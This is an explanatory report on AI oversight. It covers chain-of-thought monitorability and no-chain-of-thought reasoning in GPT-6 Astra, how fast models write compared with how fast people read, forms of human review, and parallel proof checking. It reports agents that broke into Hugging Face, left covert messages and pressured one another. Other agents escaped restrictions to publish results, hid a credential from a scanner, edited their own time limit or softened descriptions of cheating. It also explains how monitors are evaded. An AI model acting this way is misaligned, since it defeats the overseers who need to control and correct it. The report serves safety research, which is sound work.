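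Serial depth doesn't measure parallel work either. A thousand deep models that exchange vectors could do far more hidden computation than one, with little or no increase in depth if they run for the same time. Redwood Research suggests also tracking the total computation in any group of models that communicate without readable text.

Outsiders depend on companies to disclose the depth of closed models. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies report it as a multiple of a published model's depth, counted the same way. This would not reveal the model's design. OpenAI has said that the depth of its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Such a figure is reassuring only if it covers a whole response, not just one token.

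## Are the latest models writing down less of their reasoning?

At least one of the latest models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (released in September 2026), writes shorter chains of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and sometimes writes none. It also solves much harder problems than Sol when it has to answer immediately. Monitoring its chain of thought therefore reveals less about what the model did. Researchers disagree about the cause, and OpenAI has not published enough about Astra's design to settle the question.

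### Mathematics without a chain of thought

In December 2025, a safety researcher measured how well models solve mathematics problems without writing any steps. The test used 907 fairly easy competition problems, about two thirds of them from an American middle-school contest. The prompt showed ten examples, and the model then had to answer immediately. Better-known problem sets were unsuitable because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80% to 90% on them regardless of difficulty, which suggests that it had memorised the answers.

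On the new set, Opus 4.5 got 45% right. Its score rose to 51% when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler tokens. Dots, meaningless Latin text and repeating the problem several times all worked about as well. Calling the filler a distraction made almost no difference, although one reader had suspected that the model was responding to the prompt's promise of "extra space to process the problem".

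Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, was the first model to benefit measurably from having a problem repeated in the prompt. Repetition, like other filler, adds no serial depth in a standard transformer, so these gains must come from extra parallel computation. The problems involved a lot of arithmetic, and the extra tokens may help only with arithmetic.

To compare models on a more meaningful scale, the researcher estimated a no-chain-of-thought time horizon. This is how long a person would need to solve problems that the model gets right half the time without writing out its reasoning. For Opus 4.5, it was about 3.5 minutes.

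Opus 4.5 itself estimated how long each problem would take a typical qualifier for the AIME, an American high-school competition, and no person was timed. If its estimates are all double the true times, the horizon is doubled too. The estimates are least reliable below half a minute, so the weakest models got no horizon. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute number, because a constant error in the times affects every model equally.

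### Astra's jump

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar test by the UK's AISI, which put the horizon on competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such horizons had been doubling about once a year, so the gap between the two models equals roughly three years of progress at that rate. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

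*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* uses a broader set of 37 benchmarks, from chess puzzles to computer security, and concludes that Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, against 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. But this estimate depends on the awkward assumption that Astra would fail ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours. The paper added these because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the real benchmarks, and there were too few long tasks to show where its performance drops off. Without them, a curve fitted to the 31 benchmarks with short answers gave 2.5 hours, with an uncertainty range that had almost no upper limit. Adding the imaginary benchmarks lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour.

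A reader made an objection that seems right: the data don't show that Astra would fail every two-hour task, and its success doesn't depend on task length in the way the method assumes. On individual benchmarks, the horizon ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen number puzzles to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in a record of an agent's actions. Even with the imaginary tasks, the horizon for 80% success was only about a minute and a half. "Half an hour of hidden thought" is therefore a poor description of what Astra can do.

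The raw scores don't depend on any of these assumptions. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its average score was 19.5 percentage points higher. On competition mathematics, Astra scored 77% and GPT-5.5 scored 39%. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, Astra scored 55% and GPT-5.5 scored 1%. Adding 500 filler tokens raised Astra's mathematics score by another 12.4 points, about twice Opus 4.5's gain on what appears to be nearly the same set of problems. On a test of strategic scheming, however, ten filler tokens lowered the score by 14 points.

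### New questions and long calculations

Memorisation cannot explain all of the improvement. Subramani wrote 24 prompts, many of them new multi-step questions, and asked both Astra and Sol to answer without reasoning. OpenAI's software reported zero reasoning tokens for all 540 answers from each model. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

One series of questions asks which chemical element has an atomic number equal to the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is identified as the person a capital city's airport is named after, and the harder versions describe the city less directly.

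| How the question identifies the city | Astra correct | Sol correct |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital furthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can answer questions that require linking four or five facts without writing down its reasoning, while Sol can link two or three. A person who knows the facts could answer even the hardest of these questions in under two minutes. Astra is much better at some kinds of unwritten work than at others, which is another reason not to take a 30-minute horizon literally.

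LatentMathBench tests long calculations more directly. Each prompt gives starting values for a few variables and then a list of small operations, such as "b = b − d" and "c = c // b" (division that drops the remainder). The model must reply with only the final value of one variable. At a 50% success rate, Astra could handle about four times as many steps as Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times as many as GPT-4.

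The benchmark's author later found that these numbers measured more than step-by-step calculation. Astra could apparently predict the results of some long single-variable lists from statistical regularities, without doing all the steps. Multiplication and division make some results much more common than others, so a good guess is often possible. The author added versions that use only swaps, or only operations that can produce any value (addition, subtraction and a bit-by-bit comparison called XOR). All models scored lower on these, but Astra still led the others by a factor of about three.

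Even there, a network can take a shortcut by merging neighbouring swaps in pairs, as it can with the permutations of five objects. It can merge the other operations in the same way if the values stay within a small range. A model that completes 40 operations may therefore not have done 40 steps in a row.

### How OpenAI tests monitorability

A model that can solve more problems without writing may still write down its reasoning when it has the chance, so it is not necessarily harder to monitor. OpenAI tests monitorability separately, with a suite of 13 evaluations that its paper *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced. In each, the model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did.

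- Intervention tests change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer.
- Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and ask which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests ask about something that can be checked independently, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

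OpenAI compares what the monitor can infer from the chain of thought alone, from the actions and answers alone, and from everything together. The monitor for Astra was GPT-5.6 Sol.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines the score, g-mean², as the share of positive cases that the monitor detects multiplied by the share of negative cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches all the cheating but clears no honest work, so it scores 0. Random guessing gives 0.25.

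Intervention tests are harder to score, because a model that receives a hint might have given the same answer without it. Suppose it gives a certain answer 40% of the time without the hint and 70% with it. The hint then accounts for at least 30 of every 70 such answers, or 43%, and a good monitor should attribute at least that share to the hint. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that divides the share the monitor attributes to the hint by this minimum, capped at 1. A monitor that attributes 30% of the answers to the hint scores 0.30/0.43, or about 0.7.

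Chance can also make a useless hint look influential. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies OpenAI's public tests to another model, draws 30 responses with the change and 30 without it for each prompt. It uses one set of responses to choose the prompts where the change matters and another to calculate the score. Using the same set for both would favour prompts where luck had exaggerated the effect.

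### What monitors can learn from Astra

On average across the tests, a monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. The system card attributes most of the difference to Astra's shorter chains, which often leave out the evidence a monitor needs. Astra also wrote empty or nearly empty chains more often than Sol. At medium reasoning effort, Astra's chains were much shorter than Sol's, and the monitor did worse on Astra in almost every test.

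The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length. It largely closed on three tests, including one with impossible programming tasks that encourage cheating. It persisted on a test of destructive actions and on one with medical questions that include a patient's opinion. In those cases, the added information changed Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that seemed unrelated to that information. Shorter chains therefore explain most, but not all, of the decline.

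Astra also sometimes described its actions more mildly. On the impossible programming tasks, Sol tended to write that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra described the same kind of trick as ordinary reorganisation of the code. OpenAI does not consider this clear evidence of deliberate concealment. AISI found that Astra wrote in a more compressed style than earlier models, with more unclear phrases, but that its reasoning was generally still understandable.

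A monitor that saw only actions and answers did better on Astra than on Sol. Some of this reflects a real improvement, for example on the questions with a patient's opinion, where Astra's final answers more often mentioned the information that had influenced them. But on another test, Astra scored better only because it hid its violations less skilfully, and on two others the difference came mainly from the monitor's mistakes about Sol. With access to everything, the monitor still generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

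When OpenAI instructed the models to hide misconduct, Astra evaded monitors more often than Sol, but OpenAI found no sign that Astra could disguise long reasoning it needed to write down.

Before these results, the evidence was fairly reassuring. In December 2025, OpenAI examined two large reinforcement learning runs and found that training at that scale did not materially reduce monitorability. It warned, however, that two runs were little evidence and that much more training might have a different effect.

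### The dispute over Astra's architecture

Shortly before Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that the model loops some of its layers, a technique called recurrent depth. According to the report, OpenAI limits its use of the technique to keep the chain of thought useful, and the effect on Astra may be small. But the report also described concern inside the company about what would happen if developers used the technique more extensively. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

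Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied a few hours later. He wrote that the "depth of the computation graph" of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He said he wanted to prevent confused reporting from setting off a race towards unmonitorable models.

This reassured some of the critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the news very bad if true, now considered it a minor increase in depth. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but saw a serious risk that developers would keep adding loops. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research made a similar point about how far OpenAI could increase the number of loops.

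Loops are easier to add than layers, because a developer can train a looped model mostly with a few loops and run it with more later. Competition could tempt developers to add more loops this way.

Pachocki did not say whether "depth" refers to one token or to a whole response. LatentMathBench notes that the difference matters if Astra's loops share a KV cache. A reader replied that OpenAI's statements would border on lies if Astra used such a design. There is no public evidence that it does, and its good results on long calculations could have other explanations.

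### More depth, better use of it, or training for brevity?

Astra's sevenfold lead over GPT-4 on LatentMathBench is compatible with a mere doubling of depth if the model has found ways to merge or skip steps. In Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments with small transformers, about five extra layers doubled the number of permutations a model could follow. At that rate, a sevenfold increase would take only about 14 extra layers. If steps cannot be merged in pairs, doubling the layers allows at most about twice as many steps.

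Looping could also help a model link facts. Subramani suggests that a looped model gets several chances to look up facts stored in its early layers. An ordinary model that works out Einstein's birthplace in a late layer may already have passed the layers that store which river flows through that city. A looped model can run those layers again and use the birthplace to look up the river. Two networks of equal depth could therefore differ greatly in how many facts they can link.

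OpenAI thinks the main cause is that Astra is more intelligent, which would mean that it makes better use of whatever depth it has. Models had been getting better at unwritten reasoning for years before Astra, which supports this explanation. In its 2025 study, OpenAI also trained a series of models whose pre-training compute differed by a factor of up to about 100. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often match a larger one running at low effort, and was easier to monitor. But OpenAI trained each model only once, and one was far off the trend.

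Subramani objects that greater intelligence doesn't explain much, because some specific mechanism has to carry out the extra steps. The objection is fair, but training might have taught Astra such a mechanism without changing its architecture. For example, a network can learn to store facts where it needs them, or to do in one layer what used to take three.

Training for brevity is the simplest explanation for the short chains of thought. OpenAI warned in 2025 that limits on time or tokens give a model an incentive to reason less in writing. Training for brevity alone cannot explain why Astra beats Sol when neither model is allowed to write down any reasoning, but it could contribute indirectly if rewards for short chains teach a model to do more reasoning in each forward pass.

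In the system card, OpenAI says it is fairly confident that no significant training pressure acted directly on the content of the chains. It is also quite confident that architectural changes are not what made Astra better at controlling its chain of thought, for example by avoiding certain words on request. That second statement does not cover Astra's ability to solve problems without a chain, though OpenAI found that the two abilities are correlated across models. In Astra, unlike in earlier models, control over the chain also increased during reinforcement learning.

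*An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay by Pachocki, describes a less direct kind of pressure. Models now mix reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of these messages, which makes the boundary less clear between what they supervise and the private reasoning they try to leave alone.

Several experiments would help separate the explanations:

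- If Astra does use loops, OpenAI could run the same model with fewer of them. A sharp fall in its ability to link facts would point to looping.
- It could train two models of equal depth on the same data, one with loops and one without. A difference between them would show whether loops matter beyond the depth they add.
- It could test versions of Astra saved during training. If the ability to solve problems without writing was already there after pre-training, later pressure for short answers did not create it.
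- It could train copies of one model with different penalties for length, then test them with no chain of thought at all.

Monitorability scores also need to distinguish a model that didn't need to write out its reasoning from one that wrote something misleading. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) extends OpenAI's intervention score by counting only cases where the model needs its chain of thought to reach the answer. Monitoring can fail in these cases too, as the title indicates.

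Current evidence suggests that shorter chains of thought explain most of the fall in Astra's monitoring scores, but not most of its improvement when it answers without a chain of thought. That improvement could come from greater serial depth or from better use of that depth, and the public results are not enough to tell which.

### What OpenAI has committed to

OpenAI says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It has not said what the limit is. It also does not promise to keep the chain of thought readable, since it would accept other methods, such as monitoring the network's internal activations or training models to confess misconduct.

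In the meantime, OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use, both inside the company and by customers, with access to the model's chains of thought and actions. It has no plans to offer a setting that turns off Astra's reasoning. It is investigating whether it can reverse the model's increased control over its chain of thought, and is looking for training methods that make models easier to monitor without teaching them to hide things.

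The company does not present these measures as a solution. Tomek Korbak, first author on the 2025 joint paper on monitorability and now at OpenAI, called chain-of-thought monitoring a core part of the company's safety strategy with "no good substitute now", The Stack reports. Pachocki expects AI progress to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring. He writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

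Outsiders can check little of this themselves. The November 2026 *Beam Model Technical Report* compares its model with the open-weight GLM-5.3-Flash, partly because that model shows its full chain of thought. OpenAI has hidden the raw chains of thought of its reasoning models since the first one, o1-preview, mainly to avoid pressure to make the chains look good. Users are supposed to get summaries instead, but in AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long cybersecurity tasks.

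## What happens when a model reasons faster than people can read?

A model that writes 1,000 tokens per second produces more text in an hour than one person can read in a month of full-time work. People will see only a small part of that text, often after the model has acted, even if every line is in plain English. When one developer asked users to approve each action, the users approved nearly everything. Automated monitors catch more, but someone still has to decide how to respond to an alert, usually without having read most of what led to it.

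### An hour of reasoning takes weeks to read

Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of 190 studies found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so 240 words per minute is about 5.3 tokens per second. (The 10 to 20 that chat services aim for presumably allows for skimming.)

A model generating 1,000 tokens per second writes 3.6 million tokens in an hour, or about 2.7 million words. A person reading 240 words per minute would need about 190 hours to read them.

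Ordinary services are slower than this. According to Edwards (2026), in *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 writes 68.2 tokens per second at its standard speed and about 2.5 times that in a more expensive fast mode. The same month, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) announced a small programming model that writes more than 1,000 tokens per second. By August, a much more capable model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had come close to that speed, reaching up to 750 tokens per second on hardware from the chip company Cerebras, according to Er (2026) in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*. Willison (2026) reports the fastest speed, from a chip that the start-up Taalas built for one small, older model.

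| Model and service | Tokens per second | Words in an hour | Time for one person to read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 68 | 184,000 | 13 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | about 170 | 460,000 | 32 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | up to 750 | 2.0 million | 141 hours |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | more than 1,000 | 2.7 million | 188 hours |
| Llama 3.1 8B on the Taalas chip | 17,000 | 46 million | 3,200 hours |

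The reading times are rough estimates. A reader can skip repetition but has to read far more slowly than 240 words per minute to check a proof or a program.

Even a simple task can produce a lot to read. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes a team of five agents that had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. A person would need half an hour to read them, but a model running at 750 tokens per second could write them in 13 seconds.

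### What sets the speed

Fetching the model's weights from memory takes most of the time per token, so generating tokens faster requires quicker memory access, smaller weights, or more tokens from each fetch.

Cerebras takes the first approach. Its processors are the size of a dinner plate and hold a lot of memory on the chip, so the weights travel a shorter distance. Taalas built its model directly into the hardware and shrank each weight to 3 or 6 bits. A chip that fetched 16 gigabytes of ordinary 16-bit weights for every token would have to read 272,000 gigabytes per second to reach 17,000 tokens per second, about 130 times as much as Nvidia's A100 can.

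Speculative decoding gets more tokens from each fetch. A small, quick model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks all of them in one forward pass. It keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, then supplies the next token itself. If the draft has four tokens and each one has an 80% chance of passing once the earlier ones have passed, a forward pass yields on average

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4 tokens.

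The standard method leaves the large model's probabilities for each token unchanged, so the text is as legible as before but arrives up to about three times as fast.

Fast services are also becoming easier to supply. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) describes a system in which ordinary graphics chips process the prompt and Cerebras chips generate the output. The system produces five times as many tokens from the same electrical power, at the same speed for each user.

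### Where an agent's time goes

Agents also spend time running programs and waiting for experiments and people, and faster chips do little to shorten that time. Suppose an agent works for an hour, spending 40 minutes writing at 68 tokens per second and 20 minutes waiting for tests. If it writes 11 times as fast, it finishes in about 24 minutes, only 2.5 times as fast overall. It still produces about 120,000 words, which take more than eight hours to read, so people have less time to notice a mistake before it finishes.

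Waiting for people also slows work down. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users by default to approve each command or file change. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for most individual and small-team users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business users who had switched to the automated check submitted about 25% more code changes, though some of that difference may be because busier programmers switched first.

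### One fast agent or ten slow ones

Ten agents that each write 75 tokens per second produce as much text as one agent writing 750. The total reading time is the same, but mistakes spread differently.

Suppose someone needs ten minutes to notice an error. By then the fast agent has written another 450,000 tokens that may build on it. If one of the ten slow agents made the error, it has written only 45,000, and the other nine may not be affected. Ten readers can also take one slow agent each, which reduces the factor by which they fall behind from 140 to 14.

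A person supervising several agents in parallel has to divide their attention. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when needed. He goes back to reviewing actions himself when the work affects other teams.

The advantage of slow, separate agents disappears if they influence each other. In an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, described below, agents that were supposed to work alone left each other messages. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on another company's system, but went ahead after a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Someone reading only the first agent's reasoning as it hesitated would have seen its doubts but not the pressure from the second agent.

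### Four ways for people to review an agent

| Form of review | Delay between an error and its correction |
|---|---|
| Approval before each action | None, if the person refuses the action |
| Live monitoring | Seconds or minutes, if the person keeps up |
| Reading a random sample | Until the sample includes the error, which may never happen |
| Review afterwards | Hours to weeks |

**Approval before each action** would be the safest option if people paid attention. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, but most commands are harmless, so that rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. Anthropic got better evidence from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did programming work, with one clearly dangerous command among their permission requests. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.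 Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so together they would have stopped 943, an increase of about half a percentage point in the share stopped.

There are reasons to discount these results somewhat. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and those who got through 50 requests may have clicked fastest from the start. A check can also catch more dangerous commands by blocking more commands overall, and the experiment used only dangerous commands, so it couldn't measure how often the check blocks safe ones. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one block.

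But people's habits outside the experiment are consistent with its results. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had turned off permission requests or chosen not to be asked again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests off.

People look harder at larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Many of these rejections are probably about taste rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans.

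**Live monitoring** can't rely on people reading everything a fast model writes. If a model writes 750 tokens per second, a person who reads for an hour gets through only the first 26 seconds of its output. Live monitoring can work with a display that makes a particular kind of mistake visible at a glance.

Passi and Singh observed this in a biology laboratory where agents analysed videos of fruit flies. One task was to label the moments when a fly's leg was on the ground. A researcher checked the analysis with a plot of the left and right leg positions, which should rise and fall in turn when a fly walks. If they didn't, an earlier step had gone wrong. But the plot could miss errors. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that mixed them up would attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looked plausible.

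Passi and Singh found that developers tend to show users whatever is easy to display, such as a scrolling log, instead of what would help users spot a failure in time.

**Reading a random sample** is feasible. Reading 1% of an hour's output at 750 tokens per second takes about 84 minutes. This catches common problems but often misses rare ones. If a reviewer reads 1% of sessions, an error has to occur in about 300 sessions before the reviewer has a 95% chance of having seen it. Sampling is therefore likely to miss an error that does serious harm the first time it occurs, such as an agent deleting a company's database.

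**Review afterwards** gives people time to think and can reveal mistakes that the result does not show. In another of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and off. Its answer was within the permitted error, so the researchers first counted it as a success. When they went through its steps, they saw that it had measured only one fly, which happened to be close to the average, and used it to represent the whole group.

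By the time people read a model's reasoning, it may be too late to undo what the model did. In a test described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a model had instructions to post its results only to an internal chat. After about an hour of trying, it got around its restrictions and published the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI soon withdrew the post, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in a public competition cited it.

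### How long people took to notice

The best-documented case of slow human response is OpenAI's. In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their test problems. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

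| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message for other agents in a shared software store | |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team saw this and the messages |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the store | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded the store | OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt the store and restarted the tests |
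| 8 July | Set up the messages and internet access again | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16–17 July | Kept attacking OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI computing cluster | An alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible |

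OpenAI took 69 days from the first message, and nine from the break-in, to find out what its agents had done. Reading speed explains only part of the delay. People saw warning signs within about two weeks, and the June alert came within a day or so of the activity behind it. But the managers who handled the July outage did not know about the messages, and nobody connected the warning signs, which faster reading would not have fixed.

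The delay also affected training. When OpenAI reviewed earlier training runs, it found that agents had increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings, and that some had been rewarded for it. By then, training had already reinforced the behaviour, so OpenAI could not correct it just by stopping a run.

### Monitors that page people

OpenAI had automated monitors that read agents' chains of thought, but they did not run on those tests. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, though a monitor improved after an incident should do well on that incident.

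OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers in the current system. The first layer uses probes, simple classifiers that run on a network's internal vectors. A model then reviews the activity, an agent investigates, and a further automated investigation follows before people respond.

A monitor has to look at whole sessions. In one case, a model hid a login credential from a security scanner by splitting it in two, which a check of individual actions was unlikely to catch. After cases like this, OpenAI built a monitor that follows a long session from the beginning, pauses it when something looks wrong, and asks the user whether to continue. In replays of earlier incidents, the monitor and other new safeguards missed only actions that OpenAI judged minor. The monitor's first version interrupted people too often, and OpenAI has been adjusting it since.

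For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects the people it pages to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This default is sensible because doubt leads to a pause. But it applies only to alerts that somebody has classed as severe, and the staff who saw the June alert decided it did not justify stopping the test.

In 30 minutes, a model running at 750 tokens per second writes about a million words. The person who receives the alert can read about 7,000 of them, so they depend on the monitor to select the right ones. They have to judge whether the alert is real, whether to stop the work and, later, whether it is safe to restart. Half an hour is also much longer than the six-minute deadline that one of OpenAI's agents gave another. OpenAI therefore wants to eventually shut down severe cases automatically. People would then set the rules in advance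 and review the shutdowns afterwards.

False alarms can bring approval fatigue back. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 sessions a day, ten of which are harmful. It catches nine of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That makes about 109 alerts a day, of which about 100 are false. Reviewing them at half an hour each takes about 54 hours, and a person who sees eleven false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss them all.

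### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to trust machines too much, override a result, and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some uses of biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

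These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May the EU postponed them along with other high-risk rules. The Commission had proposed that the rules start by 2 December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk uses, and by 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act does not specify how much of a system's reasoning anyone has to read. It requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. This demands more than a stop button, and it fits Passi and Singh's argument that people can intervene effectively only if they know enough about an agent, can see what it is doing and can control it. But most programming agents are not high-risk systems under the Act, which also generally exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market. Article 14 would therefore probably not have covered the test that led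 to the Hugging Face break-in.

### Pausing at chosen points

One reply is that nobody has to let an agent run at full speed. Passi and Singh recommend deliberate friction, meaning points where the agent stops and a person can inspect or redirect its work. It could stop before it deletes data, spends money, publishes something or uses a new credential. Between stops, it can write as fast as the hardware allows.

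The pause has to come from outside the agent. Passi and Singh mention a Sakana AI research agent that hit a time limit on its experiments and tried to edit the code that set it. A sandbox, which isolates an agent from everything it does not need, is harder to get around. However, agents broke out of OpenAI's sandboxes, and Anthropic notes that sandboxes take a lot of upkeep because someone has to configure each new ability.

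Pauses cost more as agents get faster. Suppose a task has six stages, and a person takes five minutes to check each one.

| | Without pauses | With pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that takes 10 minutes per stage | 60 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Agent that takes 1 minute per stage | 6 minutes | 36 minutes |

With the checks, the slow agent takes one and a half times as long to finish its task, and the fast agent takes six times as long. If the reviewer is asleep or in a meeting, the wait can last hours. Companies that pay extra for fast models will therefore be tempted to drop the checks, especially if their competitors do.

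A reviewer can read only about 1,200 words in five minutes. If the fast agent writes 750 tokens per second, each stage produces about 34,000 words, so the reviewer can read less than 4% of them. A pause gives the reviewer time to decide, but they still need a reliable summary or some other way to check a long argument without reading it all.

Pausing a whole research programme is far more disruptive. After the July incident, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release and moved staff to security and alignment work. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company described the cost and the delay to its research as significant.

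## Can a slow overseer check the work of a fast reasoner?

A model has to write a long chain of reasoning in order, but many checkers can then examine different parts of it at the same time. This already works in formal mathematics. In September 2026, a computer checked a proof by about 10,000 AI agents, which had written far more than anyone could read. For work that depends on human judgement, theorists have designed debates in which two AI systems argue and a person judges a single step. The guarantees for these debates depend on strong assumptions, and experiments so far show moderate gains for human judges.

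### Writing in order, checking all at once

In a calculation of a million steps, where each line follows from the line above, the person calculating cannot start line 500,001 before finishing line 500,000. Someone checking line 500,001 also needs line 500,000, but it is already written down. A million checkers can therefore each compare one pair of neighbouring lines at the same time, then combine their verdicts two at a time, which takes 20 rounds.

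At ten seconds a step, one person needs about 2,800 hours to check everything. A thousand people dividing the same work need about three hours.

The circuit value problem shows that checking an answer can take far fewer sequential steps than finding it. Theorists believe there is no general shortcut through the sequential steps of working out a deep circuit's output. But if someone writes down the value of every gate, a checker only has to compare each gate with its inputs. A circuit of constant depth can do that for all the gates at once, however deep the original circuit was.

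In a real program, a step may also use a number that the program stored long before. *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (Babai, Fortnow and colleagues, 1991) handles this by adding two time stamps to each record of the program's history, one for the current time and one for the last time the program used the same place in memory. Sorting the records by each stamp brings contradictory records together, and takes few parallel rounds even for a very long history. Babai and colleagues note that only the checking speeds up this way. The program still has to produce the history in order.

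Language models already use the same principle in speculative decoding, where a large model checks a whole draft in one forward pass. It could also check a 10,000-token chain of thought in one pass, although writing the chain took 10,000 passes. This check shows only whether the model would have written those tokens, not whether they are right.

### One error in a million steps

An overseer who cannot check a million steps might check a random sample. If one of the million steps is wrong, checking a thousand gives a 0.1% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance requires checking 950,000. In a proof, that one wrong step can make the conclusion false.

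A probabilistically checkable proof avoids this problem by using polynomials to rewrite the proof so that any error affects almost all of it. Two different polynomials of degree at most d can agree at no more than d points. Suppose a million steps determine a polynomial of degree just under a million, and the prover writes out its values at 100 million points. Changing one step gives a different polynomial, so at least 99% of the values change.

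This makes differences easy to see, but it doesn't show that the steps are right. The full construction also turns the rule that each step must follow from earlier ones into a statement about polynomials, which a checker can test at a few random points. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a result of this kind, the PCP theorem of the 1990s. With the right encoding, a checker who reads only three randomly chosen bits of a false proof has a real chance of catching it. Repeating the test improves the odds. If one test caught a false proof half the time, 20 independent tests would miss only about one false proof in a million.

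Babai and colleagues had an early version in 1991. They imagined one reliable PC monitoring "a herd of supercomputers" with untested hardware and unreliable software. They noted that the theorem itself has to be in an error-correcting code, because otherwise the prover could supply a valid proof of a slightly different theorem, and a checker who reads only a few bits would not notice.

The prover must also commit to the proof before learning which bits the checker will read. Otherwise it could invent each answer to suit the question. In a scheme from 1992, the prover first sends a short digital fingerprint that commits it to the whole proof. This is secure only if nobody can break the cryptography behind the fingerprint. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) reports that schemes of this general type are now widely used.

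### Checking a circuit layer by layer

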